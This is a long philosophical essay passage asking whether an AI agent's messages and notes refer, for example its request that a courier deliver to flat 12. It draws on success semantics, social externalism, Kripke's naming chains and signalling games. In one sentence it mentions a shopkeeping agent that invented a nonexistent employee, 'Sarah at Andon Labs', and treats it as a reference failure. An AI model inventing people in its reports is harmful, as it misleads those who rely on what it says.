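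Nanay readily accepts that the states that guide action have limited content. In his example, Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, who is also Cary Grant. The state that guides her hand represents the position and distance of a face, but not whose face it is. Similarly, the state that guides an AI agent as it writes "flat 12" might represent only the text. But Nanay leaves the man's identity to Judy's beliefs and earlier intentions, and he does not claim to explain their content. The same agent could therefore have a guiding state that is only about the text and a plan that is about the flat.

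### True beliefs and an unreliable courier

So far the courier has mostly done as the agent asked. If he doesn't, success semantics itself has a problem. Robert Brandom argued in *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994) that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to success (quoted in Dokic and Engel). An action can fail because of something the agent has no belief about, even when all the agent's beliefs are true, so true beliefs don't guarantee success.

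In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) gives the example of someone who rightly believes that he has poured water into his flask but doesn't know that the flask has a hole. He goes thirsty even though his belief about the water is true. In the same way, the agent may be right that the woman lives in flat 12, that the parcel is at the depot and that the courier is working today. But if the courier then decides to leave the parcel behind a hedge, she doesn't receive it. Her living in flat 12 did not guarantee the delivery, so by Whyte's formula it cannot be the whole truth condition of the agent's belief that she lives there. The courier's decision is not special in this respect, because a hole in a flask raises the same problem.

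Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. If something does, that belief was false, so the failure still involves a false belief. Nanay objects that this answer works only if we define the extra belief as whatever must be true for the action to succeed, which makes it true by definition that true beliefs lead to success. If we instead define it as a belief people need before they will act, it is doubtful that they have it. Not expecting an obstacle is different from believing there is none, and people often try things that may well fail. For example, an agent could write to a courier known to lose one parcel in ten.

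González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of triviality is premature. Even if each formula is true by definition, we might still learn what a belief contributes by comparing the different actions it leads to. He sees a deeper problem with that comparison, and this problem also affects the later repairs.

### Knowledge gained by acting

Dokic and Engel try to keep the guarantee. They start from perception. If you look out of the window and see that it is raining, you are in a position to know that your eyes are working, even though you never checked them first. They think action works similarly. Someone who intentionally raises a glass is in a position to know that it was not glued to the table. She need not have thought about glue before, and she would be justified in ruling it out now. This knowledge is implicit, so she does not need a separate belief about every possible obstacle.

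González de Prado Salas objects that the agent has this implicit knowledge only when the action succeeds, because by "doing" something Dokic and Engel mean doing it successfully. To answer Brandom, they would need a false belief in the cases that fail. If the parcel arrives, the agent may be in a position to know that the courier did not abandon it. But if the parcel is left behind the hedge, nothing in the failed delivery entitles the agent to think that the courier kept going, so there is still no false belief to explain the failure.

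The proposal has another weakness when applied to AI agents. Dokic and Engel say that we gain this knowledge from the experience of acting, partly because perception guides our movements. The agent does not perceive the courier's walk, so it would have to learn from somebody that he had arrived. Being told is an ordinary way of finding something out, so the agent would not have the special kind of knowledge that comes with acting.

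Dokic and Engel also mention a blunter answer that they think Ramsey could have given. It includes all the necessary circumstances in the belief's truth condition, even those the agent has never thought of. The belief that the woman lives in flat 12 would then be true only if she lives there and the courier does not go to the pub. They consider this answer correct but insufficient, because it conflicts with our ordinary sense of what people believe.

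### Conditions that every success shares

Comparing actions is supposed to keep such extra conditions out. González de Prado Salas tests this with the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Someone might act on it by cooking pasta, which fails if the pasta is rotten, or by setting a thermometer to 100°C, which fails if the water is too salty. Each condition affects only one of the actions, so the comparison removes both conditions. But very low air pressure ruins both actions, as does someone knocking over the pot. Comparing more actions may remove these conditions too, but it is not guaranteed to remove every shared condition. The problem is worse for creatures that can act on a belief in only a few ways, such as young children and animals.

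An agent that does all its work by writing to people can use its belief about flat 12 to send parcels, inform the insurer and redirect the decorators, but each of these actions fails if nobody does what the agent asks. Because the actions all share this condition, comparing them will not remove it. The belief's content would then be that she lives in flat 12 and that people will act on the agent's messages. This includes more than we wanted, but it also differs from the view that the agent's states are only about people's compliance. An agent that can fill in online forms by itself has some actions that do not depend on anyone's cooperation, so comparing its actions can remove the condition, though the forms depend on working computers.

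Simon Blackburn gives up the guarantee of success. On his version, which González de Prado Salas quotes, a word refers to a thing if, when actions that rely on the word succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. Failures caused by lazy couriers then don't stop a word from referring. When "flat 12" gets a parcel to the woman, this is partly because she lives in flat 12, which is enough to meet Blackburn's condition.

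Messages about flat 12 also succeed partly because of something about the courier, but "flat 12" does not refer to him. Blackburn can point out that messages about flat 9 succeed because of the courier too, so the courier does not explain what is distinctive about "flat 12". But suppose a neighbour takes in everything for flat 12 and does nothing for any other flat. Every successful message about flat 12 then depends partly on her, and successful messages about flat 9 do not. Comparing "flat 12" with other words therefore does not rule her out as what it refers to. González de Prado Salas makes the same point with a bird that needs certain weather to catch flying insects but not to find worms.

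One could add that the woman's address explains the deliveries and the neighbour merely makes them possible. González de Prado Salas objects that people draw this line differently depending on what they want to know. Someone studying how birds fly will mention the air when explaining a bird's catch, and someone else will leave it out. Similarly, the woman may explain a delivery by her address, while the courier company, wondering why flat 12 never misses a parcel, will mention the neighbour. González de Prado Salas does not think this decisively refutes Blackburn.

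Nanay gives up the guarantee in another way, by requiring only that the action be more likely to succeed if the state is correct than if it is incorrect. He claims this for the states that directly guide movement, so applying it to an agent's notes about addresses extends his claim. But the requirement allows for a courier who sometimes fails.

González de Prado Salas objects that too many conditions pass the test. His example is a frog that aims its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is exactly where it aims than if the fly is anywhere else in the universe. The same is true of a spot slightly to the right, since a gust of wind may push the tongue that way.

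The problem arises for addresses in an invented housing estate with 1,000 numbered flats, where the woman is equally likely to live in any of them. The agent writes "flat 12". The courier takes parcels addressed this way to flat 12 80 per cent of the time and to flat 11 by mistake 5 per cent of the time, and loses the rest. If she lives in flat 12, the chance that she gets the parcel is 0.8, and if she doesn't, it is about 0.00005. So her living in flat 12 raises the chance, as it should. But if she lives in flat 11, the chance is 0.05, and if she lives anywhere else, it averages 0.8/999, or about 0.0008. Her living in flat 11 therefore makes success about sixty times as likely, although the agent wrote "flat 12".

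Choosing the condition that raises the chance most would rule out flat 11. It would also make the courier part of the content again, because success is even more likely if she lives in flat 12 and the courier is careful that day. Nanay could restrict the test to normal circumstances, in which nothing interferes. González de Prado Salas replies that Nanay would then have to say what is normal without relying on the content he is trying to explain. If Nanay could do that, Whyte's formula would need only the same restriction, and there would be no need to appeal to probability.

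Evolution or learning might supply the missing standard of normality, which would lead back to theories based on selection history. González de Prado Salas suspects that these theories have the same problem, though he says a proper assessment would take much more work. The past successes that shaped a state also depended on many helpful conditions. If the agent learned to use "flat 12" from parcels that the neighbour always took in, that history includes her as well as the flat.

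## Reference borrowed from a language community

The neighbour who takes in every parcel for flat 12 is a problem only if the agent's successes have to determine what "flat 12" refers to. When the woman's friends say "flat 12", nobody wonders whether they mean the neighbour. They can use the phrase correctly without ever sending a parcel, because they use it as the residents and the post office do. If the agent can do the same, its words refer because it writes in a public language, and they still refer if the courier loses the parcel or never opens the message.

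This applies social externalism, the view that what a person's words and concepts mean depends partly on how their community uses the words. It draws on Putnam's and Burge's thought experiments and on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of how names spread.

### Elms, arthritis and Richard Feynman

Like Fodor, Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech and knew both only as common deciduous trees. Yet if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have said something false, because his word "elm" referred to elms. Nothing in his own head could explain why it referred to them.

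Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, explained borrowed reference by a division of linguistic labour. He compared a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, some sell them, and some can tell whether a ring is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only the testers need to be able to recognise the metal. Putnam thought many words were like a steamship, which needs a crew, though philosophers had treated them like hammers, which one person can use alone.

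Burge's example involves a mistake rather than the ignorance in Putnam's, and it concerns a person's thoughts as well as his words. A man who has had arthritis for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and the same past, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints. Burge, as quoted in teaching notes from MIT, says that the man in this second community lacks some and probably all of the beliefs we would normally report with the word "arthritis". The man is otherwise the same, so the difference in his beliefs has to come from how other people use the word. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that the example falls far short of showing what its supporters have claimed.

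The step from words to thoughts matters for an AI agent because the agent has notes and plans as well as messages. Suppose the agent believes an address is registered as soon as the town hall receives the notice. If Burge's argument extends to agents, it has a false belief about registration, just as the patient had a false belief about arthritis.

Kripke described how names spread. Parents name a baby and talk about him to friends, and the name passes from person to person. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* quotes a passage in which someone hears of the physicist Richard Feynman in the marketplace. He cannot say what Feynman discovered and would have trouble telling him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. He still refers to Feynman, because the chain of people who passed on the name leads back to Feynman. Koch's own example is Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy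 theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. When Martha repeats this, she says something false about Obama.

On Putnam's account, "elm" refers to elms only if somebody can tell elms from beeches. Names don't need such an expert. "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle although nobody alive could recognise him. But Kripke requires that whoever picks up a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. This condition causes most of the difficulties for machines.

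Kripke's chain also explains what was wrong with "Sarah at Andon Labs", an employee the shopkeeping agent invented. Many real people are called Sarah, but the agent's use of the name led back only to its own invention.

### A chatbot that has never had a headache

Butlin, who argued that reinforcement learning can give a machine goals, has also asked whether programs that process only text could share human concepts. According to Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), he concludes that chatbots could but language models could not.

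Butlin argues that a system must be able to represent skin before it can borrow the concept of skin. Like Papineau and Shea, he holds that what a system can represent depends on its function. The function of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was to predict the next word in a text, which required information about words but none about skin.

GPT-3 did answer 64.3 per cent of the questions in one trivia test correctly. Butlin does not take this as evidence that it represented the world. A model can answer that Richard I was king of England before John because sentences to that effect are common, and for the same reason he expects it to repeat common misconceptions. Nor does it help that people later used GPT-3 for other jobs. On Butlin's account, a use can give a system's states their content only if it helped to shape the system. (A heavy dictionary does not become a book about doors because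 somebody props one open with it.)

Butlin contrasts this with a medical chatbot that asks a patient about his symptoms, works out a likely diagnosis and recommends what to do. To do this well, the chatbot would have to build a record of the patient's condition, for example that he has a red patch of skin on his calf and lives in the tropics. Its advice is likely to be good if this record is accurate and bad if it isn't. The record is therefore about the patient's skin, although the chatbot receives and produces only text.

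Having concepts also requires being able to recombine them. Anyone who can think that her skin is red and that a plant is green must also be able to think that her skin is green. Butlin expects useful chatbots to be able to do this. A chatbot that can record a swollen ankle must also be able to record a swollen abdomen. If a patient mentions a rash, it may guess that he has shingles and ask questions to test the guess.

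None of this yet shows that the chatbot has the same concepts as its patients, so Butlin turns to social externalism. Philosophers have proposed three mechanisms by which a word's reference can pass to the concepts of those who use it, and he argues that each could apply to chatbots.

One mechanism is deference to experts. Butlin thinks the clearest sign of it is a disposition to change one's use of a word to match theirs. Suppose the chatbot knows that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and calls some felt-tip pen marks a tattoo. If the patient corrects it and it stops using the word that way, this is a reason to say it has the ordinary concept of a tattoo. The experts in this example are just people who know the word.

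A second proposal comes from the philosophers Laura and François Schroeter. If you think about Hesperus twice, you don't have to check that both thoughts are about the same planet, whereas it took a discovery to show that Hesperus is Phosphorus. People can also take it for granted that a word and a thought refer to the same thing. When Butlin learned that there was a style of architecture called "prairie style", he acquired a concept that referred to whatever the phrase referred to. Similarly, a chatbot could take it for granted that its own concept of shingles and a patient's word "shingles" refer to the same illness, unless the patient was clearly using the word oddly.

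The remaining mechanism is to track the world through what other people say. Fodor had this in mind when he compared experts with instruments, and Ruth Millikan has defended a similar view. The chatbot cannot feel a headache, but its patients can tell it when they have one. If it activates a certain symbol when they report one, the symbol will occur fairly reliably with headaches and can come to refer to them.

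Someone might object that nobody can have the concept of pain or of red without having felt pain or seen red. Butlin replies that many people with severe visual impairments seem to understand the word "red". Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, understood English. Even if some concepts can only come from experience, the chatbot could have other concepts that refer to the same things and are good enough for understanding the words.

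### The patient as an intermediary

Butlin's chatbot might recommend an ointment, but the patient decides whether to buy it, much as the woman decides whether to have her boiler repaired. Butlin doesn't treat this as a problem, and on his account it need not be one, because he counts the chatbot's behaviour as successful if the diagnosis is accurate and the recommendation appropriate. Both can be true even if the patient never acts on the recommendation.

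A parcel-sending agent has a harder job, because it is supposed to get parcels delivered and not only give good advice. But it also needs an accurate record of where the woman lives, whichever courier turns up.

On Butlin's view, the community's use of "skin" can determine which concept the chatbot has, but only because the chatbot has a job that involves skin. The chatbot can have the concept even if a particular message fails, but a system without any such job has no concepts to share. His verdict on GPT-3 does not automatically apply to the models inside current agents, because developers often add reinforcement learning. Anyone who claims that a model's words refer regardless of its job needs a different argument.

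### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen, a philosopher and a linguist, give an example. Suppose that ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

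Suppose also that Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake. What he believes about Peano is true of Gödel, and he could not tell the two men apart. He differs from the ants because his use of the name goes back, through other people's uses, to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen call this the word's natural history.

Mandelkern and Linzen use the example against the common argument that language models receive only strings of symbols, and that the form of a string cannot determine what it refers to. They agree about form, but people wrote the strings in a model's training data to talk about things. The model may be unable to find out where its words came from, but Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either.

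This argument removes an obstacle but does not prove that a model's words refer. The model's use of "Peano" must also be connected to Peano in the right way, which depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, though they take a model's ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does. They compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary person who has lived his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen for exchanging text. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to chat about Peano, most people would accept that his words referred to things he had never met, and he could presumably order a parcel too.

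The claim is about a model's words, and Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish it from the claim that the model itself refers to anything. The difference hardly matters for the courier, who only needs to know which flat the words "flat 12" refer to. It matters more for the agent's goals, because the argument can cover plans that the agent keeps as written sentences, but not internal states that aren't made of words.

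### How training could pass on reference

Koch goes further while assuming that language models have no mental states. If they have none, a model cannot intend to use a name as people do, so it seems to fail Kripke's condition. But Koch argues that the condition is weaker than it looks.

He distinguishes picking up a name from using it later. Someone who has talked about Obama for years does not form an intention about the name's reference each time she says it. Her uses keep referring to him unless she decides to use the name for something else. A model without intentions cannot make such a decision, so it meets this requirement easily.

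When a speaker first picks up a name, something more must connect her future use with other people's past use. An intention can do this for people, and Koch argues that a language model's design does it for the model, because developers build it to use words as its training texts use them. Kripke wanted to rule out cases in which someone knowingly departs from the usual reference, and training a model to predict human text also rules them out. Koch adds that this depends on how people currently build language models, and someone could train a system to use words differently.

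The agent, though, learned the woman's address from her tenancy agreement and e-mails, not in training. Koch allows that a chatbot could in principle pick up a name from a message, but since most models do not learn permanently from what users write, the borrowed reference would last only for that chat. An agent that keeps notes can preserve the reference for longer. If it writes down the woman's name in March and reads the note in June, it gets the name from the note as one speaker gets it from another.

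### Whether a word's history is enough

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not in general explain its reference, using "water" as his example. In another of Putnam's thought experiments, a planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but consists of a different chemical, XYZ. People on Earth have always used "water" around H2O and never around XYZ, which may explain why their word does not refer to XYZ. But this history does not explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present wherever water was.

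Ostertag relies here on the general point that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. If John develops paresis and two other people do not, his untreated syphilis explains the contrast only if they did not have it too. The presence of H2O in the history of "water" cannot by itself explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was present as well. Similarly, people have used the word "parcel" around parcels for centuries, but wrapping was nearly always present too.

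Ordinary speakers may defer to chemists, but Ostertag argues that chemists don't consistently reserve "water" for pure samples of H2O. They ask for glasses of drinking water like everyone else. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who needs a warm bath for a reaction uses the word less strictly than one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes. For "water" to refer only to pure H2O, a speaker would have to defer to just the right uses, and history alone does not pick those out.

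This objection applies to people as much as to machines, which weakens it. Something must have made "water" refer to H2O rather than oxygen, but a child who learns the word today doesn't have to establish that reference again. A defender of borrowed reference can therefore concede that history doesn't create reference and claim only that users pass it on once it exists.

Ostertag considers how reference could pass to a machine. He points out that Kripke described the links in the chain in terms of intentions and carefully avoided the language of causes. He accepts that models' words could refer if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other people's usage, but he doubts that either is true.

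In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy object that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names such as "Peano" and words for natural kinds such as "water". The argument may not cover other words. It is unclear, for example, what object the history of "democracy" would lead back to. "Here" raises a different problem because its reference depends on where the speaker is. If an agent without a body writes "please bring it here", the courier can't work out where to go from the word's history.

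"Parcel" and "registered" are neither names nor words for natural kinds. Koch argues that borrowing extends to words for social kinds, such as "money", because people can introduce them by pointing to examples and meaning everything of the same type. That seems plausible for "parcel" but less so for "registered", because an address that looks like the examples may still not be registered. Whether an address counts as registered depends on rules that can differ from town to town.

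### Borrowing without an intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from a stronger form of Kripke's condition. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of the intentions and other attitudes of whoever produces them, and that language models have no suitable attitudes.

Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else sees the cricket bat and assumes she is talking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. They also discuss words whose meanings differ between varieties of English, such as "boot", which is part of a car in Britain and only footwear in Canada. A courier might face the same problem if an agent asks for delivery to the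 "first floor", which is one flight up in London and usually at street level in New York. If the agent has no intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that there is no fact about which floor it asked for.

"Weak deference" is their name for the idea that someone can use a word with its usual meaning just because she picked it up from people who use it that way. They think this leaves out what Kripke's aardvark example was meant to show, which is that borrowing a word requires an intention to defer. This intention can be implicit, so a child can have it without any concept of a linguistic convention. If a girl called Lucy reads about Peano on a website, she acquires a concept of him that she can use in other thoughts and that explains what she says when she uses his name. If she later named her own aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept for the aardvark.

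Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions. Before a model processes a text, software breaks it into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. "Bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. They also see no way for a model to register that its vectors stand for language, since the same kind of network can process brain scans or proteins. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, they say, it intends to predict the next token.

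Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not deny that people can learn from a model's output. They say readers treat the output as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it "ersatz meaning". On this view, the agent's message to the courier is meaningless, and the parcel arrives because the courier reads a meaning into it.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. The vector for "bat" is the same for both senses only at the start. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an earlier language model, showing that its vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for the different senses once the model had taken the surrounding words into account. This shows that a model need not treat a word's senses alike, though not that BERT meant anything by the word. The argument from training fits better with a model that has only learned to predict text than with one that developers have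 rewarded for completing tasks.

### Accepting correction

One can also argue that deference requires no intention beyond a disposition to accept correction, which Butlin gave as the clearest sign of deference. The patient in Burge's example shows this disposition. *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes how the patient "relinquishes his view" when he hears that arthritis affects only the joints, and asks what else might be wrong. Because he does not insist that he was using "arthritis" in a private sense, it makes sense to say that he was wrong about arthritis.

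The agent could respond to the clerk in the same way. Suppose the town hall has received the notice, so the agent tells the insurer that the new address is registered. The clerk then explains that an address is registered only once it is in the register. If the agent corrects its note, writes to the insurer again and keeps the task open, it is treating her use of "registered" as the standard for its own, which it can do without thinking about linguistic conventions.

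Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, gives a reason for looking at behaviour of this kind. We cannot inspect other people's minds to find out whether they refer to Paris or to electrons, so we judge by what they can do, such as answering questions, telling cases apart and accepting corrections. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on human language, but not that they refer as people do.

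Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that a disposition to change is too easy to have. A spelling checker also changes when its user adds a word to its dictionary, but it does not defer to anyone about what the word refers to. However, the spelling checker only stops underlining the word, whereas the agent changes its records, what it tells other people and when it considers a task finished. These changes are close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, since on their account an implicit intention consists in the way a speaker's concepts explain her linguistic behaviour. They would still deny that the agent has concepts, and its response to a correction does not prove that it has them.

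It also matters whose corrections the agent accepts. If the courier jokes that nothing under two kilos is a parcel and the agent rewrites all its notes, its use of the word depends on whoever wrote to it last. To defer to the community, it must be somewhat sensitive to who is in a position to know.

### Relying on someone to act and deferring about meaning

In Putnam's factory, selling gold rings and testing them are separate jobs. He observed that the division of linguistic labour depends on the ordinary division of labour, but someone can handle a thing without being an expert on the word for it. A driver may carry a lot of gold for a jeweller and still be unable to tell it from brass.

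The courier is in the same position as the driver, because moving the parcel does not make him an authority on the word "parcel". For people, "parcel" resembles "chair", Putnam's example of a word that needs no experts because ordinary speakers can all recognise what it applies to. The agent may have to rely on those ordinary speakers, and the courier is one of them, but no more so than the woman or her neighbour. If a postal company charges different prices for parcels and large letters, the people who wrote its price list decide which is which, even if they have never delivered anything.

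Suppose the courier leaves the woman's parcel at the depot because it is a soft bag and he thinks only boxes are parcels. The agent depended on him for the delivery, and the delivery failed. But the agent's request was still about the bag, and he misunderstood it. If the agent had been deferring to him about what "parcel" means, the bag would not have counted as a parcel, and he would have done nothing wrong by leaving it behind. So an agent's dependence on a person to get something done is no reason to think that it borrows the meaning of its words from that person.

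The patient in Butlin's example decides whether to follow the chatbot's advice, and he can also correct its use of "tattoo". If the chatbot recommends treatment for shingles, he is still the one who acts on it, but doctors determine what "shingles" refers to.

The clerk can have both roles for the same word. Suppose the town's rules do not specify whether an address counts as registered without the landlord's signature, and the office leaves such questions to her. She decides it does not. If the agent adopts her decision as the standard for its own use of "registered", it defers to her about the word.

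Even so, the agent could rely on her to act without deferring to her about what "registered" means, or the reverse. It could keep marking each address as registered once it had sent the notice, whatever she said, and she would still make the entries. Or it could follow her published guidance on what counts as registered and submit the address through an online form that she never sees. Her authority over the word also has limits. If the rules do cover missing signatures and she has misread them, an agent that follows her is wrong about what "registered" means in that town and should have deferred to the rules. If the rules leave the matter to her and she is off sick, a colleague can make the entry, but the agent may still have to ask her whether it counts.

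## The view that content belongs to the exchange between agent and person

The agent and the clerk could also settle between themselves what a sign means, without either deferring to anyone. Suppose the agent puts the letter R on every notice of a new address, and the clerk registers whatever arrives with an R on it. No dictionary gives the letter that meaning, but it works as a request for registration because the agent's habit of writing it fits the clerk's habit of responding to it. On the view that content belongs to the exchange, all messages get their content this way, so it is a mistake to ask what the agent refers to on its own.

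Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, defend a general version of this view. They think most theories of meaning favour one side, starting either from what the sender is trying to get across or from what the receiver makes of the sign. Planer and Godfrey-Smith argue that once we have described what both sides do, what they achieve by it and why they keep doing it, there is nothing left to explain about meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the courier reads a meaning into a message that has none, whereas on the exchange view his way of responding helps give the message its meaning.

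### A game with two flats

The view builds on a model that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. One of his examples was Paul Revere's code, with one lantern in the church tower if the British came by land and two if they came by sea.

In a version for an agent and a courier, one parcel arrives each morning, equally likely to be for flat 12 or flat 14. The agent knows which flat it is for but cannot carry the parcel. The courier can carry it but sees only the agent's signal, A or B. Both get a payoff of 1 if he takes the parcel to the right flat and 0 otherwise. The table shows the payoffs, agent's first, if the agent uses a different signal for each flat and the courier delivers to a different flat for each signal.

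| | Courier takes A to 12 and B to 14 | Courier takes A to 14 and B to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends A for 12 and B for 14 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent sends B for 12 and A for 14 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two perfect conventions are at the top left and the bottom right. In each, if only one side changes its rule, every parcel goes to the wrong flat, so neither side has a reason to change. Nothing about the letters favours one convention over the other. The agent could also send A every day while the courier always went to flat 12. The courier would then be right half the time, and neither side could do better by changing alone, but he would learn nothing from A.

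*Signals* (Skyrms 2008) shows that the players can reach a convention by trial and error. The agent has an urn for each flat, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B, and sends whichever letter it draws. The courier has an urn for each letter, which starts with one ball for each flat. After a correct delivery, each returns the ball they drew and adds another like it.

Suppose the first parcel is for flat 12 and, by chance, the agent draws A and the courier goes to flat 12. For the next parcel to flat 12, the agent has a 2/3 probability of sending A, and if it does, the courier has a 2/3 probability of going to the right door. If the agent sends B, he still has an even chance. The probability of a correct delivery to flat 12 has risen from 1/2 to 4/9 + 1/6, or about 0.61. For flat 14 it has fallen to 5/12, because the courier now tends to go to flat 12 when he receives A. But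 Skyrms reports a proof that players who learn this way reach one of the two perfect conventions with probability one.

Now suppose the agent and the courier have settled on A for flat 12, and a new courier takes over who reads A as flat 14 and B as flat 12. The agent has not changed, but every parcel goes to the wrong flat. If the agent learns from this and swaps its letters, the deliveries succeed again. A is now about flat 14 instead of flat 12, and the change began with the courier.

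It is less clear what A was about in the meantime. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) distinguish two kinds of content. A signal's informational content is how probable it makes each state of the world, which depends only on how likely the states were and on the sender's rule. Before the agent swapped its letters, A still made it certain that the parcel was for flat 12. A signal's functional content consists of the states that help to explain why both sides keep using the signal as they do. (In Shea's account of the rat in the maze, the success of a single animal had this role.) A signal has functional content only while the arrangement between the two sides is stable, so A had none in those bad weeks. Planer and Godfrey-Smith would not try to decide which kind is the real meaning, because they think it is a mistake to look for only one.

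This view helps with the renumbered building, where one courier uses the old door numbers and another uses the new ones. The agent takes part in two exchanges, so "flat 12" can be about the door that used to be number 12 in one and the door that is now number 12 in the other. The drawback is that the landlord's numbering has no bearing on what "flat 12" is about in the first exchange if the agent and that courier manage well without it.

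### What the receiver needs from a sign

The sender and receiver matter equally in the game, but some theories give the receiver a larger role. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which run into the trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call is about leopards and the second is about eagles, because these are the right responses to those dangers.

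In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) extends this idea to human language. Speakers repeat words and sentence patterns because of their effects on hearers, and hearers keep responding in the usual way because they benefit often enough. A descriptive sign is about the condition that must hold for the receiver's usual way of using it to serve his purposes. When the courier sees "flat 12" on a label, he delivers the parcel to that door. This works as it should only if the parcel is for flat 12.

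A sign can have this function and still fail often. Millikan compares the blink reflex, which protects the eye even though most of the objects that trigger it are harmless. One eccentric courier therefore does not change the content of "flat 12", because other people have long used the phrase, whereas only the agent and the courier used the letter A. For an agent that writes ordinary English, the exchange that gives its words their content is the public's long use of them, not one afternoon's e-mails.

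Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that language models can take part in the practice without having any intentions. Their training text records people using words for particular purposes, and a model learns when words recur by picking up on the factors that led people to use them. The function of a word therefore helps to explain why the model produces it, though it does not explain why the ants at the picnic left their trail. Grindrod admits that the explanation works differently for people, who do not learn to speak by analyzing massive amounts of text. His account resembles borrowed reference, but the model takes over a pattern of use that has benefited speakers and hearers, and it needs no intention to preserve a referent.

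### Describing and directing at once

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If the list and the bag do not match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls signs like the shopping list directive and signs like the inventory descriptive, and argues that some signs are both. When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the call describes food as being there and directs them to come and eat. Millikan named such signs "pushmi-pullyu representations" after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

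"Parcel for flat 12, please deliver" also both describes and directs. The description is false if the woman has moved to flat 30, and the direction is unfulfilled if the courier goes home instead. But Millikan requires more than a description combined with a request. The hen's call describes and directs with one sound, and the chicks run to her without first forming a belief about food and then consulting their wish to eat. The agent's message has separate parts for describing and directing, and a courier may think about his route and his contract before he acts on it. A label with only "Flat 12" on it is a better example, at least for a courier who takes every parcel straight to the door on its label. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that if we add this idea to the core of theories like Millikan's, every sign, not just the label, turns out to describe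 and direct at once.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith report a simpler test from Lewis. A signal is more of a description if the receiver has more discretion about what to do, and more of a command if the sender has more discretion about what to send. By this test the agent's message to the courier is mostly a command, since he goes where the agent sends him. The message about the old boiler is closer to a description, because the woman decides what to do about it.

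The clerk's entry resembles another of Millikan's examples, "The meeting is adjourned", said by the chair. If the members ignore the chair and debate three more motions, the meeting has still been adjourned, although it has not ended as everyone had reason to expect. Likewise, the clerk's entry stands even if other offices keep writing to the old address. By contrast, Millikan imagines putting up a sign saying that her road is legally closed when the town has not closed it. The sign is false, and so was the agent's premature message to the insurer.

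### Designers and deployers

Other people on the sender's side could also give the agent's words their content. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* starts from a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an e-mail account and both get messages from their bank that begin "Message for SAMUEL". The paper argues that each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The father meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank's computer generated his messages from it. The name refers because of an intention that the bank and its customers share.

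The paper gives a similar explanation for chatbots. The names a chatbot uses refer because its designers meant it to produce true and relevant sentences and succeeded. A thermostat that displays the right temperature also states a truth, though it intends nothing. Koch thought that training connects a model to the chains along which people pass on names. The paper argues instead that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. Part of its evidence about training is what ChatGPT answered when the paper's author asked. The paper's general description of training is right, but it does not refute Koch, because a system could inherit the reference of a name through statistics about how people use it.

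The model's designers have never heard of flat 12, and their general wish for true sentences is not about any particular flat. The people who deploy the agent are more like the bank. The woman typed "flat 12" into a form, meaning her new home, and a firm set up the agent to pass such details on to couriers. This arrangement could make the message about her home even if no employee ever reads it.

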